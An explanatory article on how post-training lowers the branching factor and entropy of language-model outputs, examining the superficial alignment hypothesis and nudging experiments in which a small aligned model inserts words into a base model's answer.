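# Can a short assistant-style opening make a base language model's output predictable, and does alignment select or reshape what pre-training learned?

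## Base models, aligned models and the question about short openings

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first pre-train the network to predict the text of a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and write the kind of answer that people prefer, which produces an aligned model. "Aligned" here means only that the model has been through post-training, not that its values are good. Aligned models are far more predictable than base models from one sample to the next, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may pick out a kind of text that the base model could already write, or it may change the model more deeply.

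*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, gives a well-known example of the difference. OpenAI asked both GPT-3, a base model, and InstructGPT, an aligned model made from it, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon.

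GPT-3 was trained to predict how a text continues. On a web page, a line like that could be one item in a list of exercises, and the most likely next line would then be another exercise. It could also open a forum thread, where the next post might be a reply, a joke, or a message from someone with the same problem. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that 85.3% of Dolma, an open pre-training corpus of three trillion tokens, comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. To predict such a corpus well, a model has to spread its probability over all the kinds of page on which a question can occur. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models typically respond to a question by repeating it, adding further questions, supplying background, or answering it badly.

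Even a correct answer may run on. The lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* show Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gives George W. Bush, then carries straight on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. (The slides add that better data mixtures are making newer base models more flexible, so GPT-3 probably exaggerates the gap for current ones.)

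Aligned models, by contrast, tend to start their answers the same way every time. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), Janus asked "are bugs real?" of davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model. Davinci's replies varied widely. Text-davinci-002 gave nearly identical replies, all to the effect that the question has no one answer, and often assigned the token it chose a probability above 99%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a later base model, code-davinci-002. But Yang, Li and Holtzman found the same pattern in matched pairs of open models in *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025). Alignment reduced the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of two to five overall and by up to tenfold at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2.

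### Predicting and drawing the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, and at each step the network gives every one a probability of coming next. In Barolo's illustration, after the words "The study found that", the network might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. During pre-training, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the token that actually comes next in the corpus slightly more probable. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

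The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_N to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … y_N | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁ … y_{N−1})

The probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens before it, whether the model or a person wrote them, which is why a few opening words can change the output so much.

The prompt is everything that comes before the answer, such as an instruction to reply like a helpful assistant. A prefix is the first tokens of the answer, such as "Sure, here is", when an experimenter supplies them instead of letting the model generate them. The model treats both as earlier text, but the prefix already fixes part of the answer. Lin and colleagues report that an untuned model can continue fluently from the prefix "Thank you for asking! The" to the right answer.

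Aligned models also expect a chat template, the fixed role markers and special tokens around each turn of a conversation, which makes them hard to compare with base models. According to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), base models produce worse text or copy boilerplate when they receive chat-style instructions, while aligned models insert phrases such as "Here is" when they receive a raw passage to continue. The study therefore gives the base model a document to continue and the aligned model a chat instruction that fixes the same opening words. This is a sensible compromise, but the two models still receive different inputs, which may account for some of any measured difference.

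The output also depends on how the program chooses each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce dull, repetitive text. If the program instead samples from the full distribution, it soon picks an odd token that makes the text incoherent, because the tail contains so many of these tokens, even though each one is unlikely.

Temperature, written T, changes how sharp the probability distribution is before a token is drawn. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, they become about 67%, 17% and 17% at T = 0.5, stay the same at T = 1, and move closer together above 1. When Janus raised the temperature of text-davinci-002, the variety did not come back, which suggests that an aligned model is not just a base model at a low temperature.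 At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it had moved far from the model's stock answer.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to cut off the tail of unlikely tokens. The method keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from the set. The size of the set varies with the context, from a single token to around a thousand. Yang and colleagues use T = 1.0 and p = 0.9 in their main experiments, which removes the tail but leaves the rest of the model's distribution nearly intact.

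### Entropy

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is. It is the average surprise of a draw:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Suppose that four words are equally likely to come next, at 25% each. The entropy is log 4, which is 1.39 nats or 2 bits. If one word instead has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.17 nats, or 0.24 bits. The exponential of the entropy in nats gives the effective number of options, which is exactly 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second, although four words are possible in both cases. In the second case, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 would keep only the 97% word, so the program would pick it every time.

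### What post-training does

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example prompts with good answers and continues training the model on them, using the same next-token method as in pre-training.

Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, people rank several outputs for the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in this case) adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model, directly raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where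 a program tests the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code. Developers often interleave or repeat these stages, which makes it hard to tell which stage caused which behaviour.

Supervised training alone can make a model very predictable, and RLHF does not always do so. Janus first attributed text-davinci-002's narrow output to RLHF, but later added a correction to the top of the post after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and that some RLHF models produce output with higher entropy than base models do.

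### The superficial alignment hypothesis

OpenAI suggested early on that this training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts alone. Its labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the training procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. The explanation is plausible for abilities, but it is a weaker argument about how a model chooses between answers, since a small amount of training can be enough to turn a yes into a no.

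In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its usual wording. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest themselves. They varied the prompts but kept the style of the answers uniform, and many of the answers they wrote acknowledge the question before answering it. In preliminary experiments, this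 consistent format generally improved the model's performance.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA equal to or better than GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003 in 65%. These were strong results for the spring of 2023, and they show that a good base model needs little data to start behaving like an assistant. But the study measured only the quality of a single answer per prompt from each system. It did not measure how the probabilities of all the possible answers had changed, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning preserved their relative probabilities in the base model.

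The hypothesis is still disputed, partly because its terms are loose. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Different supporters cited how few examples adaptation takes, how few parameters it has to change, or how well a good prompt works without any training. Critics, including Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after very little training, but on many tasks it keeps improving for much longer.

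Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the model's weights. In their experiments, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that was only pre-trained, however, could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. Both camps can find support in these results, because the ability depends on pre-training but post-training makes it much easier to access.

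### What a short opening could show

Yang and colleagues extend the argument from abilities to entropy. They report that a base model's output becomes much more predictable after a small aligned model inserts a few words into its answer, mostly near the start. They infer that alignment uses stylistic tokens such as "Sure" to steer a model towards low-entropy text that the base model could already produce, rather than fundamentally changing its behaviour.

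That inference combines questions that need separate evidence. One is whether the opening lowers the entropy of what follows, and by more than any other short phrase would. Testing this requires measuring entropy after both the opening and control phrases.

Another question is whether the base model, given the opening, arrives at the same distribution as the aligned model. Entropy can't answer this because it depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which words they belong to. A model that puts 97% on "yes" and a model that puts 97% on "no" can have identical entropy. When Janus asked two models for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The two models' rankings of the remaining numbers looked unrelated. Sharpening davinci's distribution would not have made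 97 its top choice.

Researchers can sometimes find a vector in a network's internal activations, called a direction, along which some property varies, such as truthfulness or resemblance to an assistant. The opening may push the base model along such a direction, and alignment may make permanent use of the same one. A fall in entropy is compatible with both possibilities but establishes neither, because many small, unrelated effects of the added words could also produce it. Matching outputs would not establish them either, because two networks can produce the same text through different internal computations.

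The selection view is that alignment mainly raises the probability of a kind of text the base model could already produce. The reshaping view is that alignment also changes the relative probabilities of answers within that kind of text, or adds new internal mechanisms. Suppose someone asks a base model what to drink in the morning, and 2% of its continuations read like an assistant's reply. Of those replies, 60% recommend tea and 40% recommend coffee. Selection would raise the 2% to nearly 100% and leave the split between tea and coffee at about 60 to 40. Reshaping might also change that split to 95 to 5.

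Both views are plausible. LIMA's thousand examples fit the selection view well. Preference training gives a reason to expect reshaping, because raters often choose between two answers that already sound like an assistant. The views differ partly in degree. If training shifted the odds between two such answers from 60:40 to 58:42, that would be compatible with the selection view, but a shift to 95:5 would be evidence against it.

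## How the number of plausible next words is measured, and what lowers it

Testing whether a short opening makes a base model more predictable requires a measure of predictability that covers a whole answer. Yang and colleagues use the branching factor (BF), the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. They build it from the entropy of a single step, and their choices in doing so affect what a fall in BF can mean.

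### From one step to a whole answer

Let P̃ be the next-token distribution after nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 has cut off its tail. The entropy of step t, given the prompt x and the tokens already written, is

H_t = −Σ P̃(y | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) log P̃(y | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The sum includes only the tokens that remain after the cut, so BF describes a model together with a sampling method. The cut lowers the entropy of both base and aligned models, and H_t is exactly zero wherever a single token has at least 90% of the probability.

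An answer of N tokens passes through N such steps. Its realised entropy is the average of the entropies it met along the way:

h(y) = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Two answers to the same prompt can have very different realised entropies. Suppose a model answers in two tokens, and the first is "Tea" or "Coffee" with 50% probability each. After "Tea" there are four equally likely second tokens, and after "Coffee" there is only one. The realised entropy is log 2 + log 4 = 2.08 nats for an answer that starts with "Tea" and log 2 + 0 = 0.69 nats for one that starts with "Coffee".

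The total entropy of the model's answers is the average of these sums, weighted by how often each answer occurs. Here it is 1.39 nats. The chain rule of entropy justifies the averaging. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so its surprisal (negative log probability) is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

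H(Y₁ … Y_N | x) = E[H₁] + E[H₂] + … + E[H_N]

The exponential of the total is the effective number of whole answers. That is 4 in the example, although five answers are possible, because one of them takes half the probability. BF spreads this number evenly over the steps:

B = exp( H(Y₁ … Y_N | x) / N )

For tea and coffee, B = exp(1.39 / 2) = 2. The model's output is as unpredictable overall as a random path through a tree that splits into two equally likely branches at every step.

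Differences in BF compound with each token. Over ten tokens, a constant BF of 12 gives 12¹⁰ effective sequences, or about 6 × 10¹⁰, while a constant BF of 1.2 gives about 6.

BF is an average over steps, so it doesn't show where in an answer the model has a choice. Yang and colleagues give the example of two trees that are both two tokens deep. In one, the model picks between two tokens at each step. In the other, it picks among four tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both trees have a BF of 2. Similarly, a model that always begins with "Sure" and then has many plausible continuations can have the same BF as one that begins in many ways but has little choice afterward. Plotting BF by position in the answer helps to tell them apart.

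### Estimating BF from samples

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues draw 50 samples per prompt. For a short sample they compute H_t exactly at each position. For a long one they use a cheaper stand-in, the average surprise of the tokens that the program actually drew:

−(1/N) log P̃(y₁ … y_N | x)

This quantity, the average negative log-likelihood, needs only one probability per step instead of the whole distribution.

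On a single step it is a poor substitute. In the earlier example of one word at 97% and three at 1%, the entropy is 0.17 nats, but the surprise of the drawn word is either 0.03 nats or 4.6 nats. Over many steps the errors cancel. To prove this, define the error at step t as

Z_t = −log P̃(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − H_t

Entropy is the average surprise, so the error Z_t averages zero whatever came before it. Errors at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, which limits the size of each log-probability and keeps each variance below some constant C. The sum of N errors then has a variance of at most N × C, and their average has a variance of at most C/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average error exceeds any chosen ε in size is at most C/(Nε²), which goes to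 zero as the answer gets longer.

The proof ties the surprise of a long answer to the realised entropy of that same answer. It doesn't make one answer representative of the others. A long answer that starts with "Coffee" gives a good estimate for the coffee branch and no information about the tea branch, which is why the estimator still averages over samples:

B ≈ exp( average over the samples of ĥ )

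Here ĥ is the exact realised entropy if the sample is shorter than a threshold, and the average negative log-likelihood, which takes less compute, if it is longer. Yang and colleagues recommend a threshold between 20 and 50 tokens. In their tests, the spread of the log-likelihood estimate had shrunk to a workable level after roughly 20 tokens.

Fifty samples are few for a tree of this size. When the researchers raised the number of samples from 4 to 64 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the estimated entropy kept rising, because a small set tends to miss the rare answers that turn into high-entropy text. They advise reading absolute BF values as lower bounds, but expect ratios between models to be more reliable if the models' output spaces are similar in size. Base and aligned models don't meet that condition very well. If anything, the estimator probably understates the base model's BF by more, and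 so understates the gap between the two.

### How far alignment lowers BF

Yang and colleagues found the two- to fivefold fall in BF using exam questions with worked reasoning (MMLU), news articles, short stories, and Cognac, a test in which the model must write on a topic while avoiding banned words. They also gave the models strings of random tokens to continue. Most of their models came from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. The ratio of base to aligned BF was largest for the random strings, at about ten, and smallest for OLMo-2, a family of open models. Summarisation, multilingual prompts and Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern.

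To rank the causes, the researchers varied alignment, model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt, one at a time, and compared the average change in BF. Alignment accounted for close to 80% or more of the summed effect on every task. That share depends partly on how much they varied the other factors, for example from 8 or 13 billion parameters to 70 billion. The result still shows that alignment has a large effect. However, the aligned models received their prompts inside the official chat template, as in normal use, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the template.

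Other researchers have since found the same gap with a different sampler. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, took 100 prompts for each of four tasks and drew 100 answers per prompt, keeping the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Their BF values for the base and aligned version of each model were:

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
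|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 → 1.16 | 5.31 → 1.51 | 4.98 → 1.15 |
| Coding | 2.08 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 1.27 | 3.24 → 1.04 |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 | 7.80 → 2.53 | 9.49 → 1.71 |
| Story generation | 4.03 → 2.11 | 8.24 → 3.07 | 8.68 → 2.16 |

BF fell in all twelve comparisons, by 6% to 82%. The smallest fall was for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, where the base model's BF was already 1.23 and had little room to drop. On mathematics, the Qwen base model was more predictable than the aligned Llama model, so a low BF doesn't show that a model is aligned.

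Comparisons across model families like this one are only rough, because BF is calculated per token and each family splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same probability distribution over texts, with a total entropy of 10 nats. If one tokenizer splits each text into 10 tokens and the other into 20, the first model's BF is 2.7 and the second's is 1.6. (Yang and colleagues say the opposite, that longer tokens give a smaller BF, but that doesn't follow from the formula when the texts are the same.) A base model and its aligned version share a tokenizer, so the ratio of their BFs is safer to compare across families than either BF alone.

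The size of the gap also depends on which tokens the researcher counts. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B continue a sentence about a startup's chief executive, and computed entropy over only the five most likely tokens at each step. Entropy averaged 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model. Counting only five tokens limits entropy to 2.32 bits and leaves out most of the tail in which a base model differs from an aligned one.

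Lowering the temperature can almost close the gap in BF between base and aligned models. At T = 0.6, with worked examples in the prompt, Yang and colleagues measured a BF of 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version on the science questions in MMLU. The base model's accuracy still varied much more between draws, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points against 16.4 for the aligned model. One reason may be that small differences in BF compound over long answers. Over 200 tokens, a BF of 1.31 gives about a hundred times as many effective sequences as a BF of 1.28.

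BF also gives every sampled answer the same weight, however long it is. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens at 1 nat per token and another has 1,000 tokens at 0.1 nats per token. Averaging by answer, as BF does, gives exp(0.55), or 1.73, while averaging by token gives 1.12. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the total entropy of an answer, including the uncertainty about where it will stop. For Gemma-3-12B's stories, BF fell by 75% after alignment, while total entropy rose by 29%, from 692 to 892 nats. The aligned model had fewer options at each step but wrote much longer stories, averaging about 1,120 tokens against 330, judging by the reported entropies, so by this measure it had more possible stories in total.

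BF also doesn't measure differences in meaning. If a model gives two near-synonyms a 50% chance each and continues identically after either, BF at that step is 2, even though the answers are equivalent. BF is only about 1.06 when one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, even if the less likely token leads to a completely different answer. Determining whether the aligned model's answers also differ less in substance requires other measures.

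Even variety of wording doesn't track BF closely. Distinct-n, a common measure of this variety, is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of such sequences. When Yang and colleagues compared it with BF, the correlation was strongly positive for some models and tasks, strongly negative for others, and absent for the rest. They attribute this to Distinct-n's sensitivity to length and to its use of a small pool of samples, whereas BF describes the whole distribution. This is a fair defence of BF as a measure of probability, but a tenfold fall in BF doesn't imply that the outputs are ten times more alike.

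### Why BF falls as an answer grows

BF usually declines over the course of an answer, in base models as well as aligned ones. It also fell as the models wrote when Yang and colleagues prompted them with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. These prompts contain no question to answer and no topic to settle, so the result counts against attributing the decline to alignment or to the topic becoming clearer.

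They use the term "autoregressive self-narrowing" to mean that a model's next-token distribution tends to become more concentrated as the model conditions on more of its own output. To separate this effect from alignment, they kept each model fixed and changed the text it was continuing. In the normal run, the model wrote the whole answer. In the other run, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the answer with random tokens and let the model continue. They then compared the two runs at the same token positions.

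BF jumped where the random tokens ended, then fell again as the model added its own text, along a curve much like that of the normal run. This happened in both the base and aligned versions of the three model pairs tested, although the aligned models' BF stayed in a much lower range and fell again faster. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave a less regular curve, but its BF stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, where sampling noise can change the shape. Alignment evidently isn't needed for BF to fall, though it does affect the level and the speed.

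The cause of the narrowing is less clear from the experiment. Unlike the model's own opening, the random block is gibberish and was supplied by someone else. BF may fall afterwards because the model is reading its own words, or because the growing amount of coherent text makes the next word easier to guess. Testing a block of sensible, human-written text of the same length would help to separate these explanations. If BF stayed low after such a block, the word "self" would misdescribe the effect, since the model's own words would not be needed to produce it.

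Some of the decline may also come from shorter answers dropping out of the average, since an average at token 500 includes only answers that reach that length. If repetitive, predictable answers run longest, the average will fall even when no single answer becomes more predictable. Cheng and colleagues found that longer answers from base models did tend to have less entropy per token. The correlation between length and entropy per token was negative in 11 of 12 cases, reaching −0.41 for Qwen3-8B on coding. Alignment raised the correlation in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often to a positive value. In their data, entropy declined over long answers from base models but stayed steadier in those from aligned models.

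Under some conditions the entropy of a base model rises instead. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, showed that the entropy of each word generated by GPT-2 and an older recurrent network drifted upwards with length, whereas a perfectly calibrated model's entropy would have stayed flat. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same in base models of up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a program and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens, and entropy per step climbed throughout. Over the same stretch of the human-written text, the models' predictions stayed equally good on average or improved slightly, so the rise came from the generated text and not from later parts of articles or stories being harder to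 predict.

Cao and colleagues explain the rise as an accumulation of errors. Sooner or later the program draws a token from the tail of the distribution that the model hardly saw in training. Once that token is in the context, the text is unlike what the model learned from, and its predictions spread over more possible next tokens. On the two prose datasets, errors accumulated at much the same rate in larger models as in smaller ones, though larger models did better on code.

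Differences in sampling and starting text may reconcile these findings. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, whereas Yang and colleagues cut off the last 10% of the probability and Cheng and colleagues kept only 100 tokens. Truncation removes the tokens most likely to take a text off course. The starting points also differ, and 128 tokens of human prose will already have settled the genre and subject, leaving less to narrow. Running the same prompts with and without truncation would show how much each difference contributes. For now, self-narrowing looks like a strong tendency under the usual sampling settings, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that it holds at every token.

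Instruction tuning and a lower temperature both counteract the upward drift. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, both reduced the entropy of the generated text and made the model worse at predicting what people had written. In the largest models, instruction tuning lowered entropy below the level that would match human text.

### When more context raises BF

The random blocks show that extra context does not always lower BF, so an opening such as "Sure" does not lower it merely by adding context. Answers rarely begin with 30 random tokens, though, and Yang and colleagues also tested prompts closer to ordinary use. They described a task, the current situation and a partial plan, then added one message of feedback and asked the model to continue. In one case, a robot was carrying a fragile package through a warehouse. In the control message, the robot had reached the corridor and the package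 was stable. In the adverse message, a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable. A third version replaced the message with random characters.

With the rest of the prompt unchanged, both the adverse message and the random characters raised BF above the control. The increase was largest in the less aligned models and close to zero in some of the most heavily aligned ones. Bad news may raise BF because it rules out the obvious next step and leaves several alternatives open. The weak response of the aligned models is harder to interpret, because BF would be low whether they had one clear way to revise the plan or fell back on a stock reply.

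Instructions can have the same effect. In the Cognac task, BF increased as the prompt banned more words. Yang and colleagues suggest that models find negated constraints hard to process. But the increase may arise simply because banning the most likely word can leave the remaining probabilities more even. Suppose that a model assigns a 70% probability to "dog" and 10% to each of three other animals, for an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the prompt forbids "dog" and the model obeys, three equally likely animals remain, and the entropy rises to 1.10 nats.

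For news articles, by contrast, BF generally fell as the researchers supplied more of the article. Across all their tasks and models, they found no consistent relation between BF and the amount of detail in a prompt. They also checked whether familiarity with the prompts could explain low BF, using a score for how likely a text is to have been in the training data. The score correlated negatively with BF for some models, positively for others and weakly for the rest.

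An aligned model can quickly return to predictable output after unexpected text. Mohammadi took one of the Llama-2 chat model's standard accounts of the computer scientist Grace Hopper, changed "She was" to "She was not", and let the model continue. The next few tokens had low probabilities as the model completed the negated sentence, but it then returned to one of its familiar descriptions and to high-probability tokens. The base model did not converge on a few fixed descriptions, even at low temperatures.

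A falling BF curve is not by itself a sign of alignment, since base models also produce one under truncated sampling. BF won't necessarily fall after an assistant-style opening, because some added text raises it. A fair test also has to compare the opening with text the base model wrote itself, because BF tends to fall after that text anyway.

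## The experiment that inserts an aligned model's words into a base model's answer

Yang and colleagues used a method called nudging to test whether an aligned model's words make a base model more predictable. A large base model writes most of the answer, and a small aligned model adds a word wherever the base model has no clearly favoured next token. Fei, Razeghi and Singh had developed the method in *NUDGING* (2024) to make large base models follow instructions without the expense of post-training each one.

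### How nudging works

The main setting is a probability threshold, for which Fei and colleagues recommend 0.3 or 0.4. The program builds an answer in a loop:

1. The base model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. If the most likely token reaches the threshold, the base model writes the next token and the program returns to step 1.
3. If not, the small aligned model reads the same text and drafts up to 16 tokens.
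4. If the draft finishes the answer, the program adds the whole draft and stops.
5. Otherwise the program adds only the first word of the draft, discards the rest, and returns to step 1.

The program inserts whole words because the base model could turn a single token into a different word. When Llama-2 models worked on school mathematics problems, the small model usually began with the token "Sure". The base model then completed it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Inserting "Sure," with its comma avoids this.

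In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a school basketball team, 26 of them are picked, and the question is how many are not. The answer is 43 − 26 = 17. The prompt asked for the reasoning steps, but Llama-2-70b on its own gave none and answered 21. In the nudged run, the base model gave no first word a high probability, so Llama-2-13b-chat supplied "Sure, I'd". The base model continued with an offer to help and then said it wasn't sure it understood. At the next uncertain point, the chat model added "So, let's", and the base model worked through the problem and reached 17.

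None of the inserted words contains a number or a hint about subtraction. But "So, let's", which came in the middle of the answer, makes an explanation more likely than a bare answer, and writing out the steps probably helped more than the polite opening did.

### Why a few words are enough

Nudging relies on the base model being uncertain at the points where an aligned model would write something different. To check this, Fei and colleagues had aligned models answer 200 questions from each of three datasets, then computed the base models' probabilities at every position in those answers. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token was not among the base model's top three.

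For Llama-2-70b on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions. That 11% included more than 80% of the alignment-related positions. Where the top probability was below 0.1, the base and aligned models disagreed more than 90% of the time.

At the other alignment-related positions, fewer than a fifth of the total, the base model gave at least half its probability to one token, while the aligned model preferred a token the base model ranked much lower. Nudging with a threshold of 0.5 or less doesn't change the base model's choice there. Alignment may have reshaped the model's preferences at these positions, so even a successful nudge doesn't show that the two models agree about the rest of the answer.

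The method also needs a small aligned model to choose roughly the same words as a large one. For Llama-2, the large model's top token was among the small model's top three at 83% of alignment-related positions on GSM8K and 70% on open-ended requests. For OLMo, the figure was only 38% to 47%, depending on the dataset.

### What nudging does for the quality of answers

Fei and colleagues tested nudging on eleven benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompts. The average scores, in per cent, were:

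| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Nudged base model | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The nudged Llama-2 model's lead over the large chat model depends on one task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. The chat model tended to reply that the chance was 50%, and scored 38.3% to the nudged model's 57.4%. Without that task, the chat model leads 58.6 to 57.9.

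Some of the improvement over the base model may come from ending the answer sooner. On the mathematics tasks, the scoring program took the last number in the response as the answer. Llama-2-70b sometimes answered a question and then wrote another one, so the program could mark a correct answer wrong. In nudged runs, the small model can end the answer before this happens.

Stopping in time can't explain everything, though, because some combinations succeeded where neither model did well alone. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27b scored 6.7% and its small aligned relative 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. The two models don't need to come from the same family. Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% of the GSM8K problems and Llama-2-7b-chat 25.5%, but the Gemma model with Llama's nudges solved 65.3%. A larger base model also improved the results substantially, while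 a larger nudging model made little difference. These results fit the view that pre-training supplies most of the ability and a few well-placed words make it usable.

Llama 3, the family that Yang and colleagues used to measure entropy, gave weaker results. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the nudging model, Llama-3-70B scored 68.5% on GSM8K, up from 39.7% without nudging. But the small aligned model scored 73.3% alone, and the large aligned model 82.8%. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, the nudged model scored 66.2%, just above the small aligned model's 64.9% and well below the large one's 78.4%. Fei and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's post-training directly improved mathematics, coding and reasoning, making the small aligned model better than the large base model at many of the tasks.

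### Measuring entropy in the nudged answers

Yang and colleagues used the same procedure to measure predictability. Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's top probability was low. They ran the test on MMLU and on Just-Eval-Instruct, a collection of the kinds of requests people make of assistants, including creative writing and coding. They plotted BF by position in the answer and made a histogram of where the inserted words fell.

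On Just-Eval-Instruct, BF fell faster in the nudged answers than when the base model continued from its own text. Most of the inserted words came early. On MMLU, BF also fell substantially, but more slowly. Yang and colleagues take both results as support for the selection view.

Self-narrowing can't account for the whole difference, because the comparison is with text that the base model wrote itself.

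The histogram is weaker evidence because insertions would tend to cluster at the start of an answer even if the small model had contributed nothing useful. The program inserts words where the base model's top probability is low, which is usually where BF is high, and BF is usually highest at the start. Measuring how much the early words helped would require comparing how often the base model's top probability later fell below the threshold with and without them.

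Yang and colleagues also take the early clustering to mean that the inserted text had a low probability under the base model. But the rule guarantees only that no token reached the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the inserted word could have a probability of 0.0001, or it could have a probability of 0.35 and be the base model's first choice. An improbable word would show that the small model had moved the answer toward text the base model rarely produces, while a probable one would only settle a choice the base model might well have made itself.

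The slower fall on MMLU could mean that an opening fixes the tone and format of an exam answer but leaves the model to choose facts, formulas and intermediate results as it goes. Alternatively, the base model's answers to exam questions may have been more predictable to begin with, leaving less room for BF to fall. Because of this second possibility, the curves should be compared by starting level as well as slope.

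### How the procedure can lower BF by itself

Nudging replaces the base model's tokens at its most uncertain steps, which can lower BF even if the inserted words don't affect what follows. Suppose a base model's answer has ten tokens, with an entropy of 2 nats at two of the steps and 0.1 nats at the other eight. The average is 0.48 nats, so BF is exp(0.48), or 1.62. Now suppose the small model writes the two uncertain tokens and the base model's probabilities at the other eight steps stay the same.

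The new BF depends on how the calculation treats the inserted words. If it leaves them out, the average entropy over the remaining steps is 0.1 nats and BF drops to 1.11. BF also drops to 1.11 if the calculation counts them using the small model's entropy and that is also 0.1 nats. BF stays at 1.62, the correct value when the inserted words change nothing, only if the calculation uses the base model's entropy at those two steps.

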